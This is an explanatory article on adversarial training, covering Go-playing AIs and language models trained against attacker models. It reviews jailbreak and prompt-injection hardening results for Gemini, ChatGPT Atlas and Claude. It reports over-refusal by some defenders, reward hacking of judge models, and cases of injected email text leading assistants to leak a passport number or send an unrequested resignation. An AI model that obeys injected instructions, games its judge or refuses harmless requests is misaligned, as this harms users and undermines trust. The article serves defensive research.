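KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer had suggested that such a network learns to judge the safety of a group locally and fails on large rings, so Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer from scratch by self-play. It won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate that at 65,536 visits it is rated slightly above the best human. A retrained ring attack still won 78% of games against it at that setting. As the transformer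 grew stronger during training, it also became more vulnerable to the original adversary, as did a convolutional network they trained for comparison.

The attack on the transformer used a lot of compute relative to its target's training, which took only 563 GPU-days. The result shows that convolution is not the only cause of the vulnerability, but it provides little evidence about how much compute an attack would need against a transformer trained for as long as KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also mention *ResTNet* (2024), a hybrid of the two designs, which was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size on a set of ring positions but remained vulnerable.

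Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likely remaining cause, though they do not rule out a more general weakness of deep learning. A lack of ring positions in training cannot be the whole explanation, because the defended versions of KataGo had trained on many rings and still misjudged new ones, even though the same simple reply defeats every ring. The networks had apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning what makes a ring vulnerable. The larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024 may do better, but Tseng and colleagues did not test them.

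### Leagues with dedicated exploiters

One response to the weakness of self-play is to train against many different opponents. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a league of such opponents. Some were exploiters, trained only to beat the main players. The main players trained against these exploiters as well as against current and older versions of themselves, so their training included games that targeted the weaknesses the exploiters had found.

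The nine rounds in Go resemble a small league with one exploiter at a time. A full league runs several at once, so they are more likely to find different weaknesses. Wang and colleagues suggest that a league may be more robust than self-play but require more computation. Neither they nor Tseng and colleagues tested one in Go. A full league against KataGo would take a great deal of computation, given how much the attackers in the nine rounds needed.

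### PATROL

Another approach is to search for a Nash equilibrium directly. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) does this for two-player zero-sum games in which both players act at the same time. It uses PPO to train several policies for each player, repeatedly matching each policy against the strongest available opponent. At the end, all the policies play one another, and PATROL keeps the strongest for each side.

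If *V*(π¹, π²) is the first player's expected return, Guo and colleagues prove that the final pair, marked with asterisks, satisfies

$$V(\pi^1,\pi^2_*)-\varepsilon \;\le\; V(\pi^1_*,\pi^2_*) \;\le\; V(\pi^1_*,\pi^2)+\varepsilon \quad\text{for all } \pi^1 \text{ and } \pi^2$$

The right-hand inequality guarantees that, whatever opponent an attacker trains, the first player's return falls at most ε below its return against its own training opponent. The error ε shrinks as training uses more games to estimate returns. The guaranteed return may still be low. In You Shall Not Pass, PATROL's first player wins only 24% of games against its training opponent, so the theorem would guarantee it a win rate of about 24% against an attacker.

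The proof assumes a smooth value function, a network large enough to represent it, and a learning rate within certain limits. It also assumes that PATROL keeps enough policies that the strongest opponent among them is the strongest possible. The experiments used two policies per player. This assumption is demanding, because the attack on KataGo succeeded with the kind of opponent that training had failed to produce. Guo and colleagues state that the guarantee does not hold for turn-based games such as Go.

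In its first test, PATROL reached the listed equilibrium in all seven small games, including matching pennies, where the other methods failed to settle. But one of the listed points is not an equilibrium. In that game, the first player chooses *x* between −50 and 50 to minimise *x*³ − 9*x*² − 2*x*³*y*², and the listed solution is *x* = 6, *y* = 0. With *y* = 0, the value is −108 at *x* = 6 but −147,500 at *x* = −50, so the first player would gain by moving. PATROL had found a point that is best only among nearby choices, which the theorem is supposed to exclude.

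In larger games, Guo and colleagues compared PATROL with self-play by matching both against the same self-play opponents. Each cell gives PATROL's win rate and then that of self-play:

| Game | As first player | As second player |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 42% / 18% | 86% / 82% |
| Kick and Defend | 85% / 45% | 51% / 54% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 55% / 44% | 80% / 79% |
| Sumo, ants | 54% / 42% | 40% / 28% |
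| Pong | 52% / 50% | 53% / 50% |
| StarCraft II | 76% / 50% | 74% / 50% |

PATROL won more often in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though several differences were small. The humanoid sumo figures are doubtful, because the two self-play opponents' reported win rates against each other add up to 123%. PATROL also took about 1.8 times as long to train, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

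Guo and colleagues then trained new attackers against both kinds of player, using Gleave and colleagues' method and a stronger one that rewards the attacker for disrupting the victim's actions. The results appear only as graphs. Attackers generally won less often against PATROL's players, except in ant sumo, where there was no clear difference. On average, they also did worse against PATROL's players than those players' training opponents did, as the theorem predicts. In the robot games, each attacker trained for about 30 million time steps. The adversary that beat KataGo needed thousands of GPU-days, so an attacker trained for longer might still find weaknesses in PATROL's players.

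## Language models trained against models that attack them

A language model writes text in response to a prompt. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, but people can often get the help anyway by rewording the request. Researchers call a prompt that defeats safety training a jailbreak. Developers usually respond by collecting jailbreaks and training the model to resist them, which leaves it open to jailbreaks that nobody has collected.

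The attack that Mądry and colleagues used on images is hard to apply to text because words, unlike pixel values, cannot change by tiny amounts. There is also no numerical limit, such as 8/255, beyond which a reworded request becomes a different one. Researchers therefore use a second language model as the attacker. It must rewrite a plain request, called a seed, without changing its meaning. This requirement replaces the allowed set *S*. Because there is also no correct label to compare an answer with, another model judges whether the answer was harmful.

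*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. AdvGame, from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, uses two models with different objectives. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGRPO, which starts with an already trained attacker and then updates the attacker and defender in turn.

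| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | Qwen2.5 (3B, 7B, 14B), Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| Attacker | The same network | A separate 7B or 8B model | A separate 7B or 14B model |
| Judge | WildGuard (7B) | Qwen2.5 32B or Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4.1 |
| Harmful seeds | WildJailbreak | WildJailbreak | AdvBench |
| Benign seeds | WildJailbreak | WildJailbreak | WildJailbreak |
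| Updates | Both roles together | Both models together | Ten steps for each model in turn |

A label such as 7B gives a model's parameter count in billions. WildJailbreak is a large synthetic collection of harmful and benign requests, and AdvBench is a smaller set of harmful ones. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 are open models from 2024, and these versions are small compared with leading commercial systems.

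### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam draws 26,000 seeds from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful and half benign. The model rewrites half of the seeds as the attacker, then answers both the rewritten requests and the unchanged ones as the defender. In each role it writes private reasoning before its public text, and the other role receives only the public text. WildGuard then labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.

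The defender gains one reward if its answer is harmless and loses the same amount if not. It gains another for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses it for the reverse. The attacker receives the opposite of both. If each reward is worth 1 point, the main outcomes are:

| Prompt | Defender's answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer without a refusal | 0 | 0 |
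| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Benign | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Benign | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The benign prompts prevent the defender from winning by refusing everything. If half of the prompts are benign, a defender that always refuses averages 1 point, while one that tells the prompts apart averages 2. The attacker also rewrites benign requests to look harmful, so the defender practices on difficult cases. A separate reward encourages the attacker to preserve whether each seed is harmful or benign, and both roles earn a reward for using the required format.

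Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised version of this game:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\;\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Here the attacker π_A writes a prompt *x*, and the defender π_D writes an answer *y*. The reward *r* is −1 for an unsafe answer and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. The theorem assumes that a refusal earns 0, because it is safe but unhelpful. Under this assumption, the defender gives a safe answer to every possible prompt at a Nash equilibrium.

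To prove this by contradiction, suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt. An attacker could keep the defender's reward at −1 by sending that prompt every time. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's reward at equilibrium is also −1. But the defender would earn at least 0 by refusing every prompt, so it could gain by switching, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

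The theorem describes an equilibrium but does not show that training reaches one, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It also defines a safe answer as one the judge rates safe, so its guarantee is only as reliable as those ratings. A defender that refuses every request would satisfy the theorem's conclusion, so the theorem does not guarantee that the defender is useful.

Liu and colleagues argue that the proof also holds when the defender must not refuse benign requests. But the proof depends on a defender that refuses everything, which this rule excludes. It would instead need a defender that refuses every harmful prompt and answers every benign one, and a real network may be unable to tell them apart that reliably.

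### Why AdvGame does not negate the defender's reward

AdvGame's developers object to giving the attacker the negative of the defender's reward, because that would make the attacker's task too easy. They want the defender to deflect a harmful request, which means replying with safe, related information. An attacker with a negated reward would succeed whenever the defender failed to do this, even if the defender produced only gibberish. Their solution is to reward the attacker for getting the kind of answer that would suit the opposite type of request:

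| Answer to a harmful request | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward if negated | Attacker's reward in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe deflection | High | Low | Low |
| Harmful answer | Low | High | High |
| Gibberish | Low | High | Low |

When a request is benign, the defender scores well if it complies, and the attacker scores well if the defender deflects. Both players score badly for gibberish, whether the request is benign or harmful, so the game is non-zero-sum. To score well, the attacker has to make the defender mistake a benign request for a harmful one or the reverse, which is the mistake the training should correct.

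This objection applies only partly to Self-RedTeam. If WildGuard labels a gibberish answer as harmless and not a refusal, the attacker gets 0 points for it on a harmful prompt, compared with −2 for a refusal and +2 for a harmful answer. On a benign prompt, however, gibberish would earn the defender the maximum score. Self-RedTeam therefore needs other checks on quality, including a penalty for moving far from the original model.

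AdvGame also avoids numerical scores. For each seed, the attacker writes two rewrites, and the judge rejects any that change the meaning. The defender writes two answers to each remaining rewrite, and the judge picks the better one. To compare the rewrites, the judge looks at the better answer to each, so the attacker trains against a slightly improved version of the defender. The winners and losers then train the models by direct preference optimisation (DPO). The defender's loss for one pair of answers is

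$$\ln\!\left(1+\Big(\frac{q_l}{q_w}\Big)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here *q*_w is the probability the current model gives the winning answer, divided by the probability the original model gave it. *q*_l is the same ratio for the losing answer, and β is 0.1. Before training, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is about 0.69. Doubling the probability of the winning answer and halving that of the losing one reduces the loss to about 0.63.

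The evidence that changing the objective helps is indirect. One version of AdvGame resembles Self-RedTeam more closely because its judge gives numerical scores. Attacks from WildJailbreak's test prompts succeeded 22.3% of the time against this version, compared with 41.1% against Self-RedTeam. But this version also uses separate attacker and defender models and a different judge, so the objective may not explain the difference.

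The developers argue that separate models matter too, because a single network that can write harmful attacks when asked is already unsafe as a defender. In their Llama experiments, the standard model refused to write any attacks, so they replaced it with an "abliterated" copy, whose tendency to refuse requests had been removed.

### A trained attacker and alternating updates

AdvGRPO takes its name from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which AdvGame's developers had found unstable in this setting. GRPO runs the same request several times, eight in AdvGRPO's single-message training, and compares each reward *r* with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the group:

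$$\hat{A}=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

If four runs earn 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, their values of Â are about −0.9, −0.9, 0.3 and 1.5. Training makes the text in the last two runs more likely and the text in the first two less likely. If every run earns the same reward, the group has no effect.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scores each answer from 0 to 10 for relevance *a*, harm *c* and detail *d*. The attacker's main reward is *a*(*c* + *d*)/200. An answer with *a* = 9, *c* = 8 and *d* = 6 earns the attacker 0.63, and an outright refusal earns close to 0. The attacker also gets a reward, with half the weight, for prompts that are coherent and faithful to the request.

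For a harmful request, the defender earns 1 minus the attacker's main reward. Half of the defender's training requests are benign, and for these it earns *ad*/100. A defender that refused everything would earn close to 1 on harmful requests but almost nothing on benign ones. As a side effect of the scoring, a relevant and detailed answer to a harmful request lowers the defender's reward even if the answer contains no harm. For example, scores of 8, 0 and 10 would still give the attacker 0.4.

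The attacker first trains alone against GPT-4.1. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that without this head start the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than finding new ones. During co-training, the system updates only the attacker for ten steps, then only the defender for ten. The results also show that removing a model's refusals is not enough to make it a good attacker. An abliterated Llama 3.1 8B succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 14.1% of held-out AdvBench requests, using one message for each. Training raised Qwen2.5 14B's success rate from 23.3% to 79.1%.

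An ablation study removed parts of the method one at a time and trained three defenders for each version. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 21.8% of the time on average against defenders trained with the full method. Starting with an untrained attacker raised this rate to 32.1%, and adding up the rewards before normalising them, instead of normalising each one separately, raised it to 30.4%. Switching between the players after every step had little effect, at 22.9%. The standard deviations of the two worst versions were 16.9 and 14.9 points, larger than their differences from the full method. With only three runs each, this is weak evidence that the trained attacker or the separate normalisation helped.

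### How much the game adds

Liu and colleagues make the most useful comparison, between self-play and "defender-only" training, which uses the same algorithm but replaces the attacker with fixed attacks. The versions below also include ordinary training on 30,000 answers that the original model wrote to benign requests, which preserves its conversational ability. Each cell gives the attack success rate after defender-only training, then after self-play.

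| Model | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65.5% / 53.9% | 32.8% / 33.0% | 19.3% / 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.6% / 48.9% | 21.4% / 22.2% | 15.9% / 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.5% / 37.2% | 10.4% / 10.6% | 8.4% / 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% / 21.4% | 23.0% / 23.9% | 13.7% / 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 43.2% / 24.0% | 45.2% / 39.6% | 26.0% / 22.1% |

DAN is a collection of jailbreaks people have used on chatbots, and the HarmBench figures are for attacks that researchers had generated earlier against other models. Self-play reduced attack success on WildJailbreak for all five models, but on DAN it made almost no difference to the four that already had safety training. The largest gains were on the test from the same collection as the training seeds, though Liu and colleagues used different parts of it for training and testing.

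The extra training on benign answers hides some of the benefit of self-play. Without it, self-play reduced the success rate of attacks on the 14B model from 12.2% to 4.0% on DAN and from 51.4% to 27.2% on WildJailbreak. But the model's ordinary answers got worse. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a stronger model, its win rate was 21.0%, versus 36.9% for the original model and 38.1% with the extra training.

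These comparisons don't isolate the effect of an attacker that learns. The defender-only models apparently trained on plain requests, so self-play added both rewritten requests and an attacker that kept changing the rewrites. Self-play also used 50% more training examples.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* includes a closer test. Its developers let the attacker learn the required format but not how to write better jailbreaks, while the defender trained as usual. They also tested versions with other parts of the method changed. These are the attack success rates for Qwen2.5 7B:

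| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores one answer at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of the models' parameters | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training against a fixed attacker reduced attack success on WildJailbreak by 53.0 points. The full game, which also trains the attacker, reduced it by 61.1 points, so about 87% of the improvement did not require the attacker to learn. Training the attacker halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak and cut those on DAN by about a third, but barely changed the result on HarmBench.

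Two other design choices had larger effects. In the full method, a running average of recent versions of each model generates the training text, which smooths out sudden changes. Without the averaging, training removed less than a third of the original failures on WildJailbreak, even though the attacker and defender were playing the same game. A well-chosen game therefore does not help much if the training is unstable.

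When the judge scored answers one at a time instead of comparing two, rewards during training were higher, but the resulting defender was less safe. The developers suspect reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in the judge's scoring. They see the same risk in using a smaller judge, with 7B parameters instead of 32B, which also gave higher rewards during training.

Self-RedTeam's judge also labels answers one at a time, so this concern applies to it too. Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that their gains are real. Training the 7B model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, improved 8 of 11 safety measures, by an average of 4.0% across the tests. Self-RedTeam's models also did better than the original models in tests that used other judges.

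AdvGRPO's experiments do not include co-training with a fixed attacker, so they cannot separate the benefit of an attacker that keeps learning from that of starting with a strong one. The attacker's strength seems to matter. Replacing the 7B attacker with a 14B one reduced the defender's failure rate on WildJailbreak from 31.7% to 21.2%, with one training run for each attacker.

### Scores that do not match between papers

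All three papers report attack success rates for Qwen2.5 7B on the same four collections of attacks, but the scores are not directly comparable. Even the original model, before any adversarial training, gets different scores. HarmBench attacks succeeded against it 31.6% of the time in AdvGame's tests, 27.8% in Self-RedTeam's and 18.8% in AdvGRPO's.

| Test | Original, AdvGame's tests | Self-RedTeam, AdvGame's tests | AdvGame | Original, AdvGRPO's tests | AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | AdvGRPO, 14B attacker |
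|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6% | 22.0% | 1.2% | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues copied the figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame from AdvGame's paper and set them beside their own measurements. Although AdvGame and the better version of AdvGRPO both end with a 4.7% failure rate on HarmBench, AdvGame removed 85% of the failures in its test and AdvGRPO removed 75% in its own.

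The comparison of refusals is more misleading, because almost all of the difference comes from how each group measured it. XSTest contains harmless requests that look dangerous. AdvGRPO's defender answered 95.6% of them and AdvGame's answered 81.2%, which Bullwinkel and colleagues list as an advantage for AdvGRPO. But the original model answered 95.6% in AdvGRPO's tests and 82.4% in AdvGame's, so neither system changed the rate by much.

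Different judges probably explain part of the disagreement. AdvGame's developers used GPT-4o to decide whether an answer was harmful, while Bullwinkel and colleagues used the classifier recommended for each test. Self-RedTeam's results on DAN show that the method of testing can matter a lot. Liu and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam reduced the 7B model's attack success rate from 39.0% to 22.2%. AdvGame's developers measured a rate of 36.3% for both the original model and the trained one that Liu and colleagues had released.

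AdvGame also used much more computation than Self-RedTeam. Each AdvGame run used 16 processors for up to 48 hours, while Self-RedTeam used four of the same type for about two to four hours. AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam in AdvGame's tests may therefore be due partly to longer training and partly to the design of the game.

### Attacks aimed at the finished defenders

Most of these tests use fixed collections of prompts, so AdvGame's developers ran three automated adaptive attacks, PAIR, TAP and GCG, directly against each finished 7B model. PAIR and TAP write readable prompts and use only the target's answers, while GCG also needs access to the target's parameters. The developers also let AdvGame's attacker try ten prompts for each harmful request, and counted a success if any of them worked.

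| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |

AdvGame resisted the readable attacks well, but GCG succeeded about five times as often as HarmBench's fixed prompts. GCG can produce text that no person would write, while AdvGame's attacker stays close to ordinary language. The developers say they designed the system only for readable attacks and suggest a separate filter could catch unreadable ones.

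Liu and colleagues ran the PAIR attack on their 7B model and found that self-play had reduced the attack's success rate from 30.5% to 18.5%. They also tested X-Teaming, an attack that spreads over several messages. It succeeded on 76% of harmful requests against the original 14B model and 66% against the trained one. Self-play had used only single messages, so the model had not trained against this kind of attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attackers that hold conversations of several messages, but they tested their defenders only on fixed prompts.

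Stronger attacks would probably do better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found that attackers who adapt to a defence can get past existing protections against jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an assistant reads. The three automated attacks on AdvGame ran with their default settings. The reported tests also did not include training a new attacker against the finished defender, which is how researchers exposed weaknesses in KataGo's later versions. AdvGame's own attacker is a weaker test because the defender had trained against it.

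### Refusing harmless requests

A defender can lower its attack success rate by refusing more requests, so that rate means little without a matching test on harmless requests. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* reports that LifelongSA, another system that trains an attacker and a defender in turn, has an attack success rate of 0.1% on WildJailbreak but answers only 11.2% of the benign requests in the same collection. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with LAT, a method that attacks the values inside the network instead of its prompts. Llama 3.1 8B trained with LAT answered 0.4% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 92.4% for the original model.

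The benign requests in the three games prevented anything that severe, but they did not remove the problem. AdvGame's Qwen model answered 94.4% of WildJailbreak's benign test requests, down from 100%, and its Llama model answered 69.9%, down from 98.8%. The developers think the Llama attacker was too weak to write benign requests that looked convincingly harmful, so the defender had little practice telling them from harmful ones.

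A stronger attacker did not help AdvGRPO in the same way. Replacing the 7B attacker with the 14B one made the defender safer but reduced the share of benign WildJailbreak requests it answered from 95.6% to 88.8%. That attacker rewrote only harmful requests, so it could not give the defender difficult benign ones. The two results are compatible if what matters is the attacker's skill with benign requests.

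When Self-RedTeam trained Llama by self-play without private reasoning, the model had an attack success rate of 2.4% on WildJailbreak but answered only 52.8% of benign requests. Adding private reasoning raised the share of benign requests answered to 85.2%, and attack success to 14.0%. The extra training on benign answers raised these figures further, to 93.6% and 21.4%. Some of the first model's safety therefore came from refusing too often.

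Qwen2.5 14B needed the private reasoning less than Llama did. Without that reasoning or the extra training, it answered 94.8% of benign requests, kept its conversational ability and was safer on all three tests in the earlier comparison than when trained with the full version of Self-RedTeam. The full version is a better compromise for Llama than for Qwen.

### Attackers that repeat themselves

Training rewards an attacker for succeeding, so once it finds an attack that works, it has no incentive to find other kinds. The defender may then learn to resist one kind of jailbreak and remain vulnerable to the rest. Liu and colleagues measured the variety of attacks by training one attacker against a fixed defender and another through self-play. They had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each into 35 categories of tactic.

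The most common category accounted for 86.3% of attacks against the fixed defender and 29.8% in self-play. A standard measure of variety is 2 to the power of the entropy, which gives the number of equally common categories that would be just as varied. By this measure, the attacker used the equivalent of 1.9 tactics against the fixed defender and 4.6 in self-play. In self-play, the attacker has to find new tactics as the defender learns to resist the old ones.

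Self-play seems mainly to have kept the attacker's attacks from becoming less varied. Liu and colleagues measured variety by how similar the attacks were in meaning, and found that the self-play attacker's attacks were only about 4% more varied than those of the model before training. Much of its advantage over the other attacker came from that attacker losing variety.

AdvGRPO's attackers also settled on a few ways of framing a request. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that keep the attacker's choice of words more random. One made the attacks slightly more varied but reduced their success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%, and applying it more strongly produced incoherent text. The other had almost no effect on variety. Both methods act on individual words, so they can change an attack's wording without changing the idea behind it.

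They ran this experiment against a fixed GPT-4.1, so it does not show whether an adapting defender would have kept the attacker more varied. Liu and colleagues also used a fixed defender when they saw an attacker collapse onto one tactic. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that a narrow attacker explains their co-trained defender's weak result on DAN, where 24% of attacks still succeeded. They suggest rewarding the attacker directly for using new strategies, or adding jailbreaks from other sources to the defender's training.

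### Two models that cooperate

Safety training can also be a cooperative game. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang, Smith and colleagues, 2025) introduced WaltzRL, which trains one model to answer users and another to give it feedback on safety. Training rewards the feedback model when its feedback improves the first model's answer. The researchers reported fewer unsafe answers and fewer refusals of harmless requests.

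WaltzRL avoids the problem of an attacker that aims for gibberish, because neither model gains when the other fails. Its feedback model can also correct excessive refusal, whereas the adversarial systems need carefully chosen benign requests to discourage it. But without an attacker, the game does not search for new jailbreaks as the answering model improves. The pair's robustness to unfamiliar attacks therefore depends more on the prompts its developers supply.

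## Deployed assistants hardened against instructions hidden in web pages and files

An assistant that reads email or browses the web takes in text from strangers, who can use that text to attack the user. This is called indirect prompt injection, usually shortened to prompt injection. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise new messages, and one message contains an instruction to forward the user's passport number to a certain address. The assistant may obey the instruction as if the user had written it, instead of treating it as part of the text to summarise. The attacker only has to send an email, share a calendar entry or publish a web page.

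Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not solve the problem of hidden instructions, because they can ask for something that is usually harmless, such as forwarding an email. The model has to work out who is giving the instruction, even though it receives the user's request and the retrieved material as one stream of text. It also has to finish the user's task, so it can't stop whenever a page contains an instruction.

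### Retraining as a slow game

Developers train assistants to resist injected instructions with a slower version of the adversarial training loop used for image classifiers. An automated attacker searches for injections that work on the current model. The developer trains the next version to ignore them and releases it, and the attacker searches again. The loop is slower because a product may get only one round per release, while Mądry and colleagues' algorithm generates new attacks for every batch of images.

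This procedure resembles a game if the attacker searches again after each update and the model trains on what it finds. If the model trains only on attacks that worked against its predecessor, the developer is patching known failures. Liu and colleagues call this a "reactive, disjoint loop". Self-RedTeam and AdvGame avoid it by updating the attacker and defender together. KataGo's developer patched known failures, and retrained attackers got past each patch.

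### Gemini

The most detailed account from a developer is Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Gemini 2.0 fictional conversations containing private details such as passport numbers, and hid an attack in an email or calendar entry that the model retrieved. The attack succeeded only if Gemini used a tool to send the private detail to the attacker. The attacker could not see the conversations, so the same attack text had to work in many of them.

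Three programs searched for such texts. TAP and Actor-Critic used a language model to write and revise readable attacks, while Beam Search added random fragments of text and kept those that helped. A fourth program turned successful attacks into thousands of variants. The researchers paired these variants with responses that completed the user's task and ignored the injection, then trained Gemini 2.5 on the pairs. They also trained it with reinforcement learning. The training data included attacks that exploited the email tool but none for the calendar tool.

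They then ran the same three search programs against Gemini 2.5. Each cell gives the success rate of the best attack on new conversations, with the number of queries used to find it in brackets.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% (2,700) | 53.6% (2,160) | 100% (4,320) | 94.6% (2,160) |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% (540) | 40.8% (1,560) | 96.8% (16,740) | 59.6% (12,480) |
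| Beam Search | 74.8% (12,519) | 4.2% (12,519) | 98.6% (125,188) | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47% in attack success rate, measured in percentage points (from 89.4% to 42.1%). A real attacker would use whichever program worked best, and the success rate of the best program fell from 99.8% to 53.6% for email, but only from 100% to 94.6% for the calendar tool. TAP also needed fewer queries to find its best attacks after training than before.

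Before running these new searches, the researchers had tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% to 18%, which made the new model look much safer than it was. Nasr and colleagues found the same problem with other defences tested only on fixed attacks.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the injection training, because the two models differ in many other ways and Shi and colleagues did not test a version of Gemini 2.5 without it. They think that Gemini 2.5's greater ability probably limited the improvement against readable attacks, so the training may have helped more than the table shows. They also report no noticeable harm to ordinary tasks. Their evidence includes a score of 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between answers, which was similar to other leading models' scores. Without a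 score for Gemini 2.5 before the injection training, they cannot rule out a small loss.

A simple warning was more effective than training in the hardest case. When the researchers placed an instruction not to reveal private information after the retrieved text, TAP's success rate through the calendar fell to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But such a warning could also stop a user from deliberately sharing a passport number with an airline, and Shi and colleagues add that it may work less well against more complex attacks.

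Google's later disclosures seem to be thinner. A 2026 comparison by VentureBeat lists no published prompt injection test for the Gemini 3 models.

### Atlas

OpenAI's procedure for Atlas, a web browser with an assistant that can click and type for the user, is closer to a game. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. Before choosing an attack, this model can try it in a simulator, read the assistant's reasoning and actions, and revise the attack several times. Outside attackers cannot see that reasoning. In one successful attack, a planted email made the assistant send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

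OpenAI then trained new versions of the assistant against its best attacker, concentrating on the attacks that still worked, and released one version to all Atlas users. It also used the attacks to improve monitoring and the instructions given to the model. But it did not publish attack success rates from before or after the update, the number of attempts, or any measure of the effect on ordinary tasks, so the size of the improvement is unknown. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, the updated assistant detected the injection in OpenAI's demonstration, but a spokesperson declined to say whether successful attacks had measurably decreased.

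TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play. In figures OpenAI published in 2026, about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, the average success rate was 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the latter two being other versions of the model. OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than Sol.

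### Claude

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began testing a browser extension in 2025. It reported that new safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2% in its first tests. By November 2025, it was also training Claude with reinforcement learning on simulated web pages that contained injections, rewarding it for recognising them and refusing to obey them.

For its November report, Anthropic used an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. These are the shares of attacks encountered by the model that succeeded:

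| Model | Without safeguards | With older safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The safeguards include classifiers that scan incoming material for injections and change how Claude responds when they find one. For Opus 4.5, the improved safeguards reduced successful attacks by more than four-fifths. The difference between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 without safeguards may partly reflect better training against injections, but the models also differ in other ways. Anthropic did not report results for Opus 4.5 without that training, or measure the effect on ordinary tasks.

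Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026) describes a growing library of attacks from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. Anthropic adds each attack that succeeds against a current model, and the library informs the training of later models and safeguards. Keeping old attacks should make new models less likely to lose resistance to them. The process is broader than a game between two networks because many of the attacks come from people.

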